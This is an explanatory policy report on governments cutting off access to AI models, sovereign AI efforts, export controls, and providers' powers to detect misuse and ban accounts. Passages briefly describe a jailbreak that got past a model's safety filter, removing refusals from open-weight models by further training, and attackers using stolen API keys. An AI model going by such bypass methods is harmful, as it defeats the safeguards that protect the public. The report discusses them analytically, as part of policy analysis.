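One of the main objections to Chinese AI apps is that they send users' data to China. Running a Chinese model on a properly isolated server on the premises removes this objection because the data stays in the building. The model could still have hidden behaviour, and a government might worry about this more with a Chinese model than with an American one. CAISI described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed".

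Several governments have restricted the use of AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In early 2025, Taiwan told its government agencies and critical infrastructure not to use it, and Australia banned the company's products from federal government systems. A defence law that the US Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Rules like these can apply to a copy run on an operator's own hardware as well as to the app, so the operator has to check the exact wording. They may also cover contractors. A firm that supplies both hospitals and the military might find it simplest to avoid restricted models everywhere.

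The United States has considered going further. Mozilla's report, updated in September 2026, says that Washington debated a ban on open models that summer and decided against it. In December, WIRED was reporting possible new restrictions on Chinese AI companies, according to The Rundown AI. Such restrictions could include sanctions on Moonshot, which might stop an American hospital from buying support or downloading the next Kimi. A ban on use would force the hospital to switch off a model that still worked. A licence cannot override the law where the operator is based, even for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai advertises as having "no regional limits", as SemiAnalysis notes.

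An American operator that chooses Ergo over Kimi gets a model that is about three months behind by Raschka's measure, though it may lose nothing on Amazon's private programming tasks. For a hospital that needs half a year to approve any model, that lag probably matters less than not having to replace the model in a hurry. A European operator that wants to avoid both American and Chinese models gives up more. Mistral Large 4, the French model in Amazon's comparison, scored 39.4 on the same tasks, while Ergo scored 65.4.

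## Do countries need their own AI to be safe from a cutoff?

A country can keep its essential services running through most cutoffs without building models as good as America's. It needs a model that is good enough for the work, computers it controls, and people who can run both. Since June 2026 many governments have wanted more than that, and they call their goal sovereign AI. The term usually means AI that a country can keep running without another country's permission, though its advocates disagree about how much the country has to own. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) reports that about 46 countries are spending public money on some 135 sovereign AI projects.

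### Three kinds of control

Control of data is the easiest kind of control to get. A country keeps its records on servers at home, where its own law applies. This can protect patients' privacy, but a German hospital with its records in Frankfurt would still have lost access to Fable 5 on June 12. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, says that hosting computing in France might give the government something to bargain with but "would not suffice" to prevent an American cutoff.

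Control of operations means a domestic company or agency runs the model with its own staff on its own machines. The June order would not have affected an open-weight model run this way. A licensed copy of a closed American model might have kept working, as the Pentagon's copies of Claude did after the February break, but Anthropic would probably have had to tell a foreign operator to stop using it.

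A country that controlled the whole chain, with its own chips, data centres and models, would be safe from both a model cutoff and a chip embargo, but no such country exists. A report by Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, and colleagues found that no nation could develop AI entirely alone, not even the United States or China. America's best AI chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines.

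| What the country controls | Effect of the June 2026 order | What other countries could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | Loses Fable 5 | Any foreign model it uses |
| Operations, with a licensed American model | Copy might run, but without permission | The licence, new versions, chips |
| Operations, with an open-weight model | None | New versions, chips |
| The whole chain | None | Nothing, in theory |

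Keeping access despite the order is a low standard, however. A utility that ran a French model was unaffected on June 12, but it had never had a model as capable as Fable 5.

### What the White House told its allies

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the order. Keir Starmer's government had spent the weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Nusca (2026) reported in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* that the refusal also applied to the other G7 countries, and that an official had told the New York Post that an exception would be "completely illogical".

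The White House was gentler in public. It said it had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to a Reuters report carried by Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Diplomats also told Reuters that they had discussed with Lutnick a scheme to give access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

The refusal is known only from anonymous officials, but later events fit it. Lutnick's first exemption went only to American organisations. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* also reported that officials thought Trump was more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for Britain alone, and he later lifted them for everyone. But the EU still lacked Mythos on July 1, when a European Commission spokesman said the Commission hoped to get the model through Anthropic's programme for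 vetted defenders and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Allies' access to new American models was still changing in the autumn. In September the White House reportedly wanted to review these models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By October 11 it had reportedly dropped that demand (Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). British officials had wanted this outcome but had no right to it.

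### The case for national capacity

French president Emmanuel Macron told the summit it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models, but he called their response "strictly nationalist". WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that he pleaded with Trump to share the technology and promised more money for French AI as a fallback if cooperation failed.

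Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, also argued mainly for access. ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* cites people familiar with the meeting as saying he told the leaders that democracies needed the most advanced models to protect critical infrastructure. In public he was vaguer, writing that access to AI must be "broad and inclusive", according to IANS's *G7 Summit* (2026). His argument has some force because attackers do not need their target's government to approve their tools, so a power company that loses its best security model may face the same attacks the next day.

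British critics complained more directly about relying on American suppliers. Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said the order had suddenly cut off British hospitals, companies and researchers from Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, said national security was now more about "code than cannons" and blamed British regulators for putting safety ahead of building AI. Nolan (2026) quotes both in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Carns probably overstated the immediate harm, since the model had been public for three days and neither Nolan nor The Next Web names a hospital that depended on it.

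Britain has set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to support domestic developers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure relies on a single provider. His warning is a good argument for a second supplier, but that supplier doesn't have to be Canadian unless the danger is a government order that covers every American company.

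### What Europe plans to build

The European Commission had announced its plans on June 3, nine days before the order. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe must not depend on others for the technologies that keep hospitals running and energy grids stable. The package includes proposals to support chipmakers and to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It aims for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but Nolan reports that the Commission had not yet confirmed where the money would come from.

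The most concrete project is a set of AI gigafactories, large computing centres where companies, researchers and public bodies could train and run models. There will be at least seven, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), a page on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The EU and its members would contribute up to €10 billion, and the Commission expects private investors to add €20 billion. Bidding closed on November 12 and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027 (ERA Portal Austria, 2026), so the gigafactories will come too late to help a hospital that loses access to its model this winter.

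Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former Siemens chairman who is now the EU's envoy for industrial AI, proposed a more ambitious target on November 30. He wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to rise from under 5% to 15% by 2030, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). He also recommends a European company to design chips, and European models for industry, research and cybersecurity. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same 15% share in September.

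Tripling Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity is much harder than tripling its capacity, because the rest of the world keeps building. If world capacity doubled every year, it would be 16 times as large after four years, and Europe would need 48 times as much as it has now to go from a 5% share to 15%. Newer chips do more work in the same building, but everyone else can buy them too.

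### The case against

American technology giants spend about twenty times as much as the EU's AI gigafactory programme, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. Europe's leading developer, Mistral, was in talks in June to raise money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's (Semafor's *White House Anthropic block set to dominate G7*). Mistral's newest model trails Ergo on Amazon's private programming tasks. A government that made hospitals use a weaker domestic model would leave them slightly worse off every day in order to avoid a large loss from a cutoff that might never happen.

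The gigafactories would also run on foreign chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies. The US government could therefore stop Europe from expanding or repairing the centres by blocking chip exports, but this would take years to cause the disruption that a model cutoff can cause in an evening. National computing capacity therefore gives a country much more time to respond, though the country still depends on foreign suppliers.

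Data centres in Europe may not serve Europeans. Industrial Info Resources found no statement of how much gigafactory capacity the EU would reserve for European users and how much American companies could rent. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that France relies on foreign investors for much of its own data-centre expansion, including a SoftBank plan worth up to €75 billion. The French AI and Digital Council warns that France will have gained little independence if the computing power goes mainly to large American technology companies.

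Also, 135 national projects are likely to duplicate a lot of work. Each country has good reason to adapt a model to its own languages and laws, but little reason to pay separately for the enormous computation that teaches a model general skills. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies technology regulation, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models. She doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race.

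Keeping essential services going would cost far less than competing with the best American models. A server that can run Ergo costs about $450,000, so a thousand would cost $450 million, a little over 1% of the planned spending on gigafactories. In the earlier example, a bank used two such servers to process 250 billion tokens a year, so a thousand could serve 500 banks of that size. The price excludes buildings, electricity and engineers, and the country would have to reserve the servers for emergencies or be able to take other users off them. Still, a government worried mainly about hospitals and power companies could start with these servers.

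### American clouds with local operators

US cloud companies offer a compromise called a sovereign cloud, which separates a customer's data and services from the company's global network and limits who can operate them. Amazon opened a European one in Germany in January 2026. Amazon's German subsidiaries run it, with staff who live in the EU. Amazon says the cloud could keep working without a connection to the rest of the world, and that its European staff would have a copy of the source code they need to maintain it.

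Microsoft and Google go further by letting European companies operate their technology. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's services in France. Delos Cloud, part of the German software company SAP, offers them in Germany. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's technology. The US government would find it harder to give orders to these operators than to Amazon's German subsidiary, whose parent company is in Seattle.

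American authorities can still demand the data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a company subject to US jurisdiction must comply with a valid legal demand for data it controls, wherever it stores the data. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft executive in France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's approval. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but added that this had never happened. Bleu and S3NS are better protected because they have French owners, but much depends on how much control Microsoft and Google keep in practice. Customers can encrypt stored records and hold the keys themselves, but a model normally needs an unencrypted prompt to answer it.

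US law can also stop the service. The French AI and Digital Council gives the example of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The Council thinks a long, large-scale cutoff of ordinary cloud services is unlikely. If one happened, Bleu could keep its machines running, but the US government could forbid Microsoft from sending it updates, and the software would gradually become unsafe to use.

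Hosted AI is also vulnerable because the model may belong to another American company. The June order would have required Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from a sovereign cloud as well. A hospital that wants to be safe from such an order should ask whether the cloud's local staff can run an open-weight model there without help from the United States.

### Why a few suppliers have so much power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observed that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, because people want to connect where others already have. A government that has legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of using it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company through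 which banks send each other payment instructions. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the EU.

The theory describes American AI quite well. A few companies in one country supply the best models, and the Commerce Department could within hours stop foreigners from using two of them. The CLOUD Act also gives the US government a way to see some of the data.

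But a bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, while a hospital can use any model that writes good notes, regardless of what other hospitals use. Providers get their power from better models and scarce computing capacity, and these advantages are easier to erode than a network that everyone has joined. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so if the United States denied foreigners the best AI, they would probably still have useful models.

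*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), which Farrell and Newman edited with fellow political scientist Daniel Drezner, includes critics who question how far the theory extends beyond finance and the internet. Another common objection is that a government weakens a hub by exploiting it, because others look for ways around it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab made a similar point to Nolan about the June order, saying it might give Washington more leverage for a while but encourage allies to rely less on American AI.

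Experience suggests that countries will be slow to leave a foreign AI supplier, even after a cutoff. Kerry was in office when Edward Snowden revealed American internet surveillance in 2013, and he recalls that Europeans immediately began looking for alternatives to American technology. Thirteen years later, the EU still gets about 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. Countries may leave an AI supplier faster because open-weight models already exist, but their anger after a cutoff doesn't reliably predict what they will have built ten years later.

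### China can restrict exports too

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or API.

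The Chinese draft is therefore almost the reverse of the June order, which cut off foreigners' use of hosted models. Under the draft, a European company could keep sending requests to a server in China, but a Chinese developer might need permission to install a restricted model in the company's own data centre. The draft could thus restrict the safer option for a critical operator, which is to run the model on its own machines.

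The exemptions considerably reduce the effect of the controls, which would not apply to technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. A hospital could therefore keep the version of Kimi it has downloaded. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. But future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, so the next version of Kimi might need a licence.

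Until the ministry adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). No foreign operator is publicly known to have lost access to a Chinese model because of the draft. But the draft shows that a country that switches to Chinese models to escape American controls could become subject to Chinese controls.

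### Sharing, bargaining and specialising

Countries that cannot afford the best models could build capacity together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. In June, Canada announced a plan to help such countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies, according to the Associated Press article *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The Canadian developer Cohere, which bought the German company Aleph Alpha this year, is offering G7 countries ownership of their models, data and computing power.

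Countries that built a model together could avoid much of the cost of duplicating each other's work, but they might cut each other off or argue over scarce computing power in a crisis. They could reduce both risks by giving every member a copy of the weights from the start and agreeing in advance how much computing power each could claim. A member that left could then keep using the model if it had somewhere to run it.

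Other governments want guaranteed access to American models, which would be cheap and would give their hospitals and banks better tools than a consortium could build soon. But an ordinary alliance is not enough to secure it. Britain belonged to Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains, when the White House reportedly refused its request in June. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the heads of the two companies proposed an American-led coalition at the summit to set rules for AI, but the leaders made no binding commitment.

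A useful agreement would have to specify what happens if the US government decides to withdraw access. It might promise several months' notice, continued service for named hospitals and power companies, or a copy of the model that the ally could run during a dispute. An American president could still break the agreement, but might hesitate to break a specific promise to an ally.

Mutual dependence could give him another reason to hesitate. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that von der Leyen told the G7 that Europe and America use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so sharing models was in their "mutual interest". The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reported that experts who advised the office listed Europe's market, regulations and industry as sources of leverage. The strongest example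 is probably ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Macron made a similar argument when he warned that American AI companies would lose value if their government could switch off customers at will.

This kind of leverage works better as a deterrent than as a remedy. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, chip factories would keep using the machines they have, and Europe would eventually run short of chips too. But a European bank could lose access to its AI model the same evening the US government ordered a cutoff. The threat of an export ban might persuade the US government not to issue the order, or to withdraw it sooner, but the bank would still need a fallback until access returned.

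Small countries have less to bargain with, and Roy Ka-Wei Lee argues in The Straits Times that Singapore should own the software, tests and human checks around a model, so that operators can switch models when they have to. He would also support open and regional models such as SEA-LION, which Singapore developed for South-East Asian languages, but he does not think the country should try to build every kind of advanced model. In his example, a public service would send routine questions to a small local model and difficult ones to the best model available, while officials made the sensitive decisions. If the best model became unavailable, the service would slow down or lose some features but keep running.

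## What would safety enforcement lose if access could not be cut off?

AI companies would lose most of their ability to notice and stop criminals. A provider that hosts its model can see misuse, refuse requests, ban accounts, and withdraw or repair the model. A hospital or power company that runs its own copy is safer from a cutoff because the provider lacks most of these powers over it. The providers' own reports suggest that these powers stop some serious crime, though often only after the criminals have stolen something.

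### Four powers, and where they survive

A provider can look for misuse in the requests that pass through its computers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators follow up leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, and try to identify who is behind the activity. This can reveal crimes that no single request would. For example, an account that translates thousands of affectionate messages to hundreds of different people is probably running a romance scam, even though any one of those messages would look harmless on its own.

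Refusal stops a request before the user can do any harm, and the provider does not need to know who the user is. But it also blocks honest people with similar requests, such as Hugging Face's security team. Banning stops a user who would otherwise keep rewording a request until it worked. But if the account belongs to an integrator, banning it because of one criminal could also cut off hundreds of hospitals. Providers therefore depend on integrators to police their own users. OpenAI wrote that it uses custom contracts with large partners partly to ensure that "the integration provides for safety at scale".

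A developer can recall or repair a hosted model for every user. After Anthropic retrained the filter that had failed to stop the June jailbreak, everyone who came back to Fable 5 got the new filter. A developer that finds a similar flaw in an open-weight model can publish a better version, but criminals can keep using the old one.

| Power | Public API | Dedicated cloud, as at the Pentagon | Licensed weights on the customer's hardware | Open weights |
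|---|---|---|---|---|
| See misuse | Provider | Customer, and perhaps the cloud company | Customer; provider only if the licence requires records | Whoever runs the copy |
| Refuse requests | Training and filters | Training; filters if the customer accepts them | Training; filters if the software includes them | Training, until someone removes it |
| Ban a user | Provider, at once | Customer or cloud company | Customer; provider can end the licence | Nobody, unless the user rents from a host |
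| Recall or repair | Provider, for everyone | Provider offers a new version and the customer decides | Same as in a dedicated cloud | Developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude: training, safeguards that can intervene during use, and a usage policy. If the model's weights were transferred, only the effects of training would be certain to go with them.

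The customer can still monitor its own staff. A hospital has good reason to, since it might be liable for what an employee does with its server. The provider's absence matters more when the organisation itself is doing something wrong. For example, an agency that used a model to spy on its own citizens would be unlikely to report it.

When a model's weights are open, users can train away its refusals with far less computing power than it took to make the model. A company that rents out open models can monitor its customers and ban them, but a banned customer can download the same model and run it on another machine.

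### What the misuse reports show

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). These totals don't show how much harm the bans prevented. They include accounts banned because people used Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and one person can open many accounts. More misuse, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups could each explain the increase.

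Detailed investigations cover far fewer accounts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had disrupted more than 40 networks in about twenty months, and thought these networks were mostly using AI to do familiar things faster. Both findings can be true because OpenAI's total includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking.

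Refusing a request may not stop the operation behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The wider effort appeared to involve hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, many of them Chinese, running on local machines.

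The refusal therefore kept ChatGPT out of the plan but didn't stop the campaign. OpenAI's ability to see the reports was arguably worth more, because it let the company tell the public about the operation. If the user had edited those reports on a local model too, OpenAI would have known nothing about it.

Providers often find misuse late. OpenAI banned a group in Cambodia that was probably cheating hundreds of people a month with a fake dating service, although this estimate comes from the scammers' own messages. OpenAI began investigating another Cambodian operation only after a tip from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). An AI provider and a messaging company may each miss a crime that the other can recognise, because the provider sees what a scammer writes and the messaging company sees who receives it.

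Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, contains more serious examples. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole over 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money for it, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. In another attack, they went from the first break-in to mass data theft within hours.

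Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to ShinyHunters and alerted victims and the authorities. These steps came too late to protect the data already stolen, but they may have spared later targets and helped victims fix the security flaws in their systems. Nobody can say how many attacks the bans prevented, because the attackers could have opened new accounts or moved to another model.

Some attackers used stolen API keys instead of their own accounts. One ran a campaign against European political organisations for a month, using only keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. ShinyHunters affiliates used another victim's key for about three weeks. At first, this activity looks to the provider like the customer's own.

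A critical operator could lose access because of somebody else's crime. If a thief used a hospital's API key to attack a bank, Anthropic would have to disable the key quickly, and every hospital tool that relied on it would stop working. The hospital can limit the damage by giving each system a separate key, and can make theft less likely by guarding the keys as carefully as its most important passwords.

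Hosting also protects the model from theft. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased version of Claude. The group had stolen keys from an AI company in an earlier break-in, but it never reached the model. A provider can cancel stolen keys but could not cut off access to a stolen copy of the weights.

In all these reports, the providers judge their own work. They choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable, not as typical misuse. The reports include no estimate of how much misuse the companies missed. The providers also benefit if readers conclude that hosted models are safer than open ones. Outsiders have confirmed that some of the crimes happened, but this is not evidence that the bans worked. Microsoft published its own account of a method the Russian group used, and the FBI warned the public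 about a scam that OpenAI had found.

Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation, and says safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well be part of the reason, but Fable 5 was also open to the public for only about two of the nine months. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, an American payments company's analysis of its customers' spending, found that even in its first month back, Fable 5 made up just 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Criminals may have had little time to use it, or may have found it too expensive.

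Appeals figures are one of the few sources of information on mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and granted 42,000 of them, or about 11%. In the previous six months it had granted about 3%. Its bans may have become less accurate, or more of the people it wrongly banned may have appealed. Anthropic does not say how many of the appeals came from business customers or how long those customers waited for a decision, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

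### Do cutoffs push users towards models nobody can watch?

Some critics of the June order worried that it would make AI less safe in the long run. If governments and providers cut off honest customers too often, or for poor reasons, those customers may move to open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider can detect or stop misuse. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group predicted in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring" models from outside the United States.

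For this to happen, customers would have to leave because they feared a cutoff, not just to save money, and choose a model on their own hardware over another hosted one. In Gordon's article, Japan was considering a move from Anthropic to OpenAI, so an American provider would still monitor its requests.

The argument also requires that the people who leave matter for safety. When a hospital starts writing its notes on a local model, the provider loses very little useful information about crime. Criminals leave because providers ban them for good cause, so fairer treatment of hospitals would not bring them back. The stronger, indirect version of the argument is that honest customers who move to open models give their developers money and a reason to improve them, and anyone can then misuse the better models.

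The shift towards Chinese models began before the order. In the week that ended with the order, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers, were already Chinese. Chinese developers also saw an opportunity in the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 just after it and told the public that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Its shares rose more than 30% in a day. By July, Chinese models held all five top places on OpenRouter (Minevich, 2026, *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*).

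OpenRouter attracts developers who find it easy to change models. It also measures usage in tokens, which gives a lot of weight to cheap, heavily used models. Price is an obvious reason for the shift. A million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, more than fourteen times as much.

Ramp's data from ordinary American businesses show a much smaller change. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that the share of AI-buying companies paying for platforms such as OpenRouter, which offer both open and closed models, rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the share at 6.4% in August. It grew by about 0.26 percentage points a month from January to June and 0.3 from June to August, so the order made hardly any visible difference.

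The companies that use these platforms were mostly adding them to the AI services they already used. In June, 93.2% of these companies also paid Anthropic, and they spent about 23 times as much on AI per employee as the typical company. The share of all American businesses that paid Anthropic rose from 42.4% in June to 43.8% in August, even though Anthropic's best models had become unavailable overnight.

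These figures support the reply that most customers stay for quality and convenience, though quality may matter less than that reply implies. Few businesses were willing to pay for Fable 5, which Ramp called the best model on the market. Many seem content with a cheaper model from a company they already know. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found several firms testing open models in August, but an engineer at the consultancy PwC said he did not yet see them in use "at scale". According to Kulp and Fortune (2026), open models appeal to firms mostly because they lower costs, give more control, and keep data away from a possible competitor.

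Even people with a strong reason to avoid monitoring sometimes use hosted models that are monitored. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese groups that disguised their location to use ChatGPT for propaganda, though they could have run Chinese models without any American company watching. OpenAI could not tell why they chose ChatGPT. Their posts attracted little attention, so the choice does not seem to have helped them much.

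However, Ramp's data do not capture the kind of move that critics predict, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own server pays no platform. The data also leave out foreign companies, which had the most reason to worry after June. Kulp notes that open models are more popular in highly regulated industries, which may include many critical operators. The order was also a mild test of customers' loyalty, because Anthropic's older models kept working throughout.

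Trying to stop people from moving to open models could hurt businesses that rely on them. In July nearly 200 American startups told Trump that a ban on Chinese open models would put hundreds of startups out of business, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*. They have an interest in cheap models and may be exaggerating, but some companies plainly depend on them already. Four days later, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported further opposition. Anthropic competes with open models, so its opposition is harder to explain as self-interest than the startups' is.

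Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, pointed out that governments had generally failed to control software exports, as with encryption in the 1990s. But encryption programs were small enough to run on any computer, while the best open models need a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Governments can therefore slow the spread of the largest models somewhat by restricting chips, but they have much less chance of controlling small ones.

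The evidence so far suggests that cutoffs have changed what customers talk about more than what they buy. A longer cutoff, or one that took away a model that hospitals had used for a year, could have a much larger effect.

### Who should be able to cut off access?

A provider can act fastest because it already has the evidence. When criminals can go from breaking in to stealing data within hours, someone has to be able to close an account without asking permission. The strongest objection is that the provider decides cases in which it has an interest. Anthropic cut off Windsurf when one of Anthropic's competitors was about to buy it, and a user who appeals a ban is asking the company that imposed it to admit a mistake.

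A government may have intelligence that no company can see, and it can consider dangers to people who are not the provider's customers. But it can also use this power to punish its critics, as Judge Lin found the Trump administration had done in February. Its standards may also have little to do with safety. When the Commerce Department lifted the June order, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Foreign users, such as a hospital in Paris, have no say in what those interests are. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* treats the episode as proof that a threat Europeans had discussed for years was real.

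A court has to hear both sides and give reasons, but its great weakness is slowness. Judge Lin took 17 days to suspend the February orders, and a ruling that slow would have come after most of the June shutdown had passed. Judges could instead approve a cutoff in advance, as they do with search warrants, sometimes within hours. They would then usually hear only from the government, and few could assess a technical claim about a jailbreak on their own.

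An independent body with its own engineers could do better on the technical questions, and it would have no product to sell. But it would depend on the provider for records of what users did, on the government for intelligence, and on politicians for its appointments and budget. The public would also find it harder to know whom to blame if the body made a bad decision.

How much these objections matter depends on the kind of cutoff. Banning a scammer requires speed, and a mistake affects one customer, so the provider is the natural choice to make the decision, as long as someone else can hear a serious appeal. Withdrawing a model from everyone affects millions of people who have done nothing wrong, so the case for an outside check is much stronger, even if the check takes a day or two.

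### Five proposals, tested on three cases

Most reform proposals sound reasonable in general, so it is more useful to ask what each would have changed in the Cursor dispute, the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and the June order.

| Proposal | Cursor | Pentagon | June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days' minimum notice | Two more weeks before the proposed shutoff | A slower exit for civilian agencies, if the rule bound the government | Nothing, if the rule had an emergency exception |
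| Duty to serve vetted critical operators | Nothing | Possibly a duty on Anthropic to keep supplying | Two weeks less without Mythos 5 for some American operators |
| Graduated restrictions | Little, because OpenAI already acted in stages | The end of one contract instead of a government-wide ban | Perhaps limits on security work instead of a shutdown |
| Independent review | A check on OpenAI's fears about SpaceX | An early test of the kill-switch claim | An early test of the jailbreak |
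| Public takeover of a failing provider | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

#### Minimum notice

A notice rule would have helped Windsurf more than any of these three. Cursor already had 76 days, and a 90-day rule would have moved the shutoff from November 12 to November 26, still before the two companies reached their agreement. The rule would also need an exception for crime, because otherwise an attacker would keep access for three months.

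The harder choice is whether to make an exception for national security. The Commerce Department would have used such an exception in June, but without one, a government that discovered a real danger would have to leave the model available while criminals rushed to use it. A compromise might let the government restrict new users at once but give existing critical operators a few days, which would still have been far better than the hour and a half that Anthropic reportedly had.

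The February order is the strongest argument for a rule that binds governments when they are customers. Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days, although nobody had suggested that their use was an emergency. A few months' notice would have done the government little harm and given agency staff time to find substitutes.

#### A duty to serve

Electricity companies generally cannot refuse customers just because they dislike them, and AI companies could have a similar duty towards hospitals, grid operators and other customers with verified identities. If the government had drawn up its June list of exempt American organisations in advance, and the law had protected them, they could have avoided losing Mythos 5 for two weeks. Foreign operators would have benefited only if the duty covered them too.

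In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic might have had to keep supplying Claude under such a duty, because few organisations are as clearly critical as the armed forces. Legislators would then have to decide whether a supplier could keep its limits on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. If it could not, the duty would give the Pentagon the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic had refused. A law that covered only civilian services would avoid this problem.

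Providers would also need to keep the ability to disable a stolen access key, even a hospital's. Rather than forbid this, the law could require them to give the hospital a new key within hours.

#### Graduated restrictions

Under this proposal, a provider or government would have to try a milder measure before a full cutoff. OpenAI did something like this with Cursor when it withheld new models but left the old ones running.

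A gradual approach could have helped the most people in the case of the June order. The government was worried about cyberattacks, while most users were writing documents or ordinary code. Fable 5 already passed some risky requests to an older model, so Anthropic could have sent all security requests there until it had fixed the filter. The government could fairly have objected that someone had just found a way past the filters, so a measure that relied on them might fail too. Limiting Fable 5 to customers whose identity Anthropic had checked would have been safer, but it would have excluded many more people.

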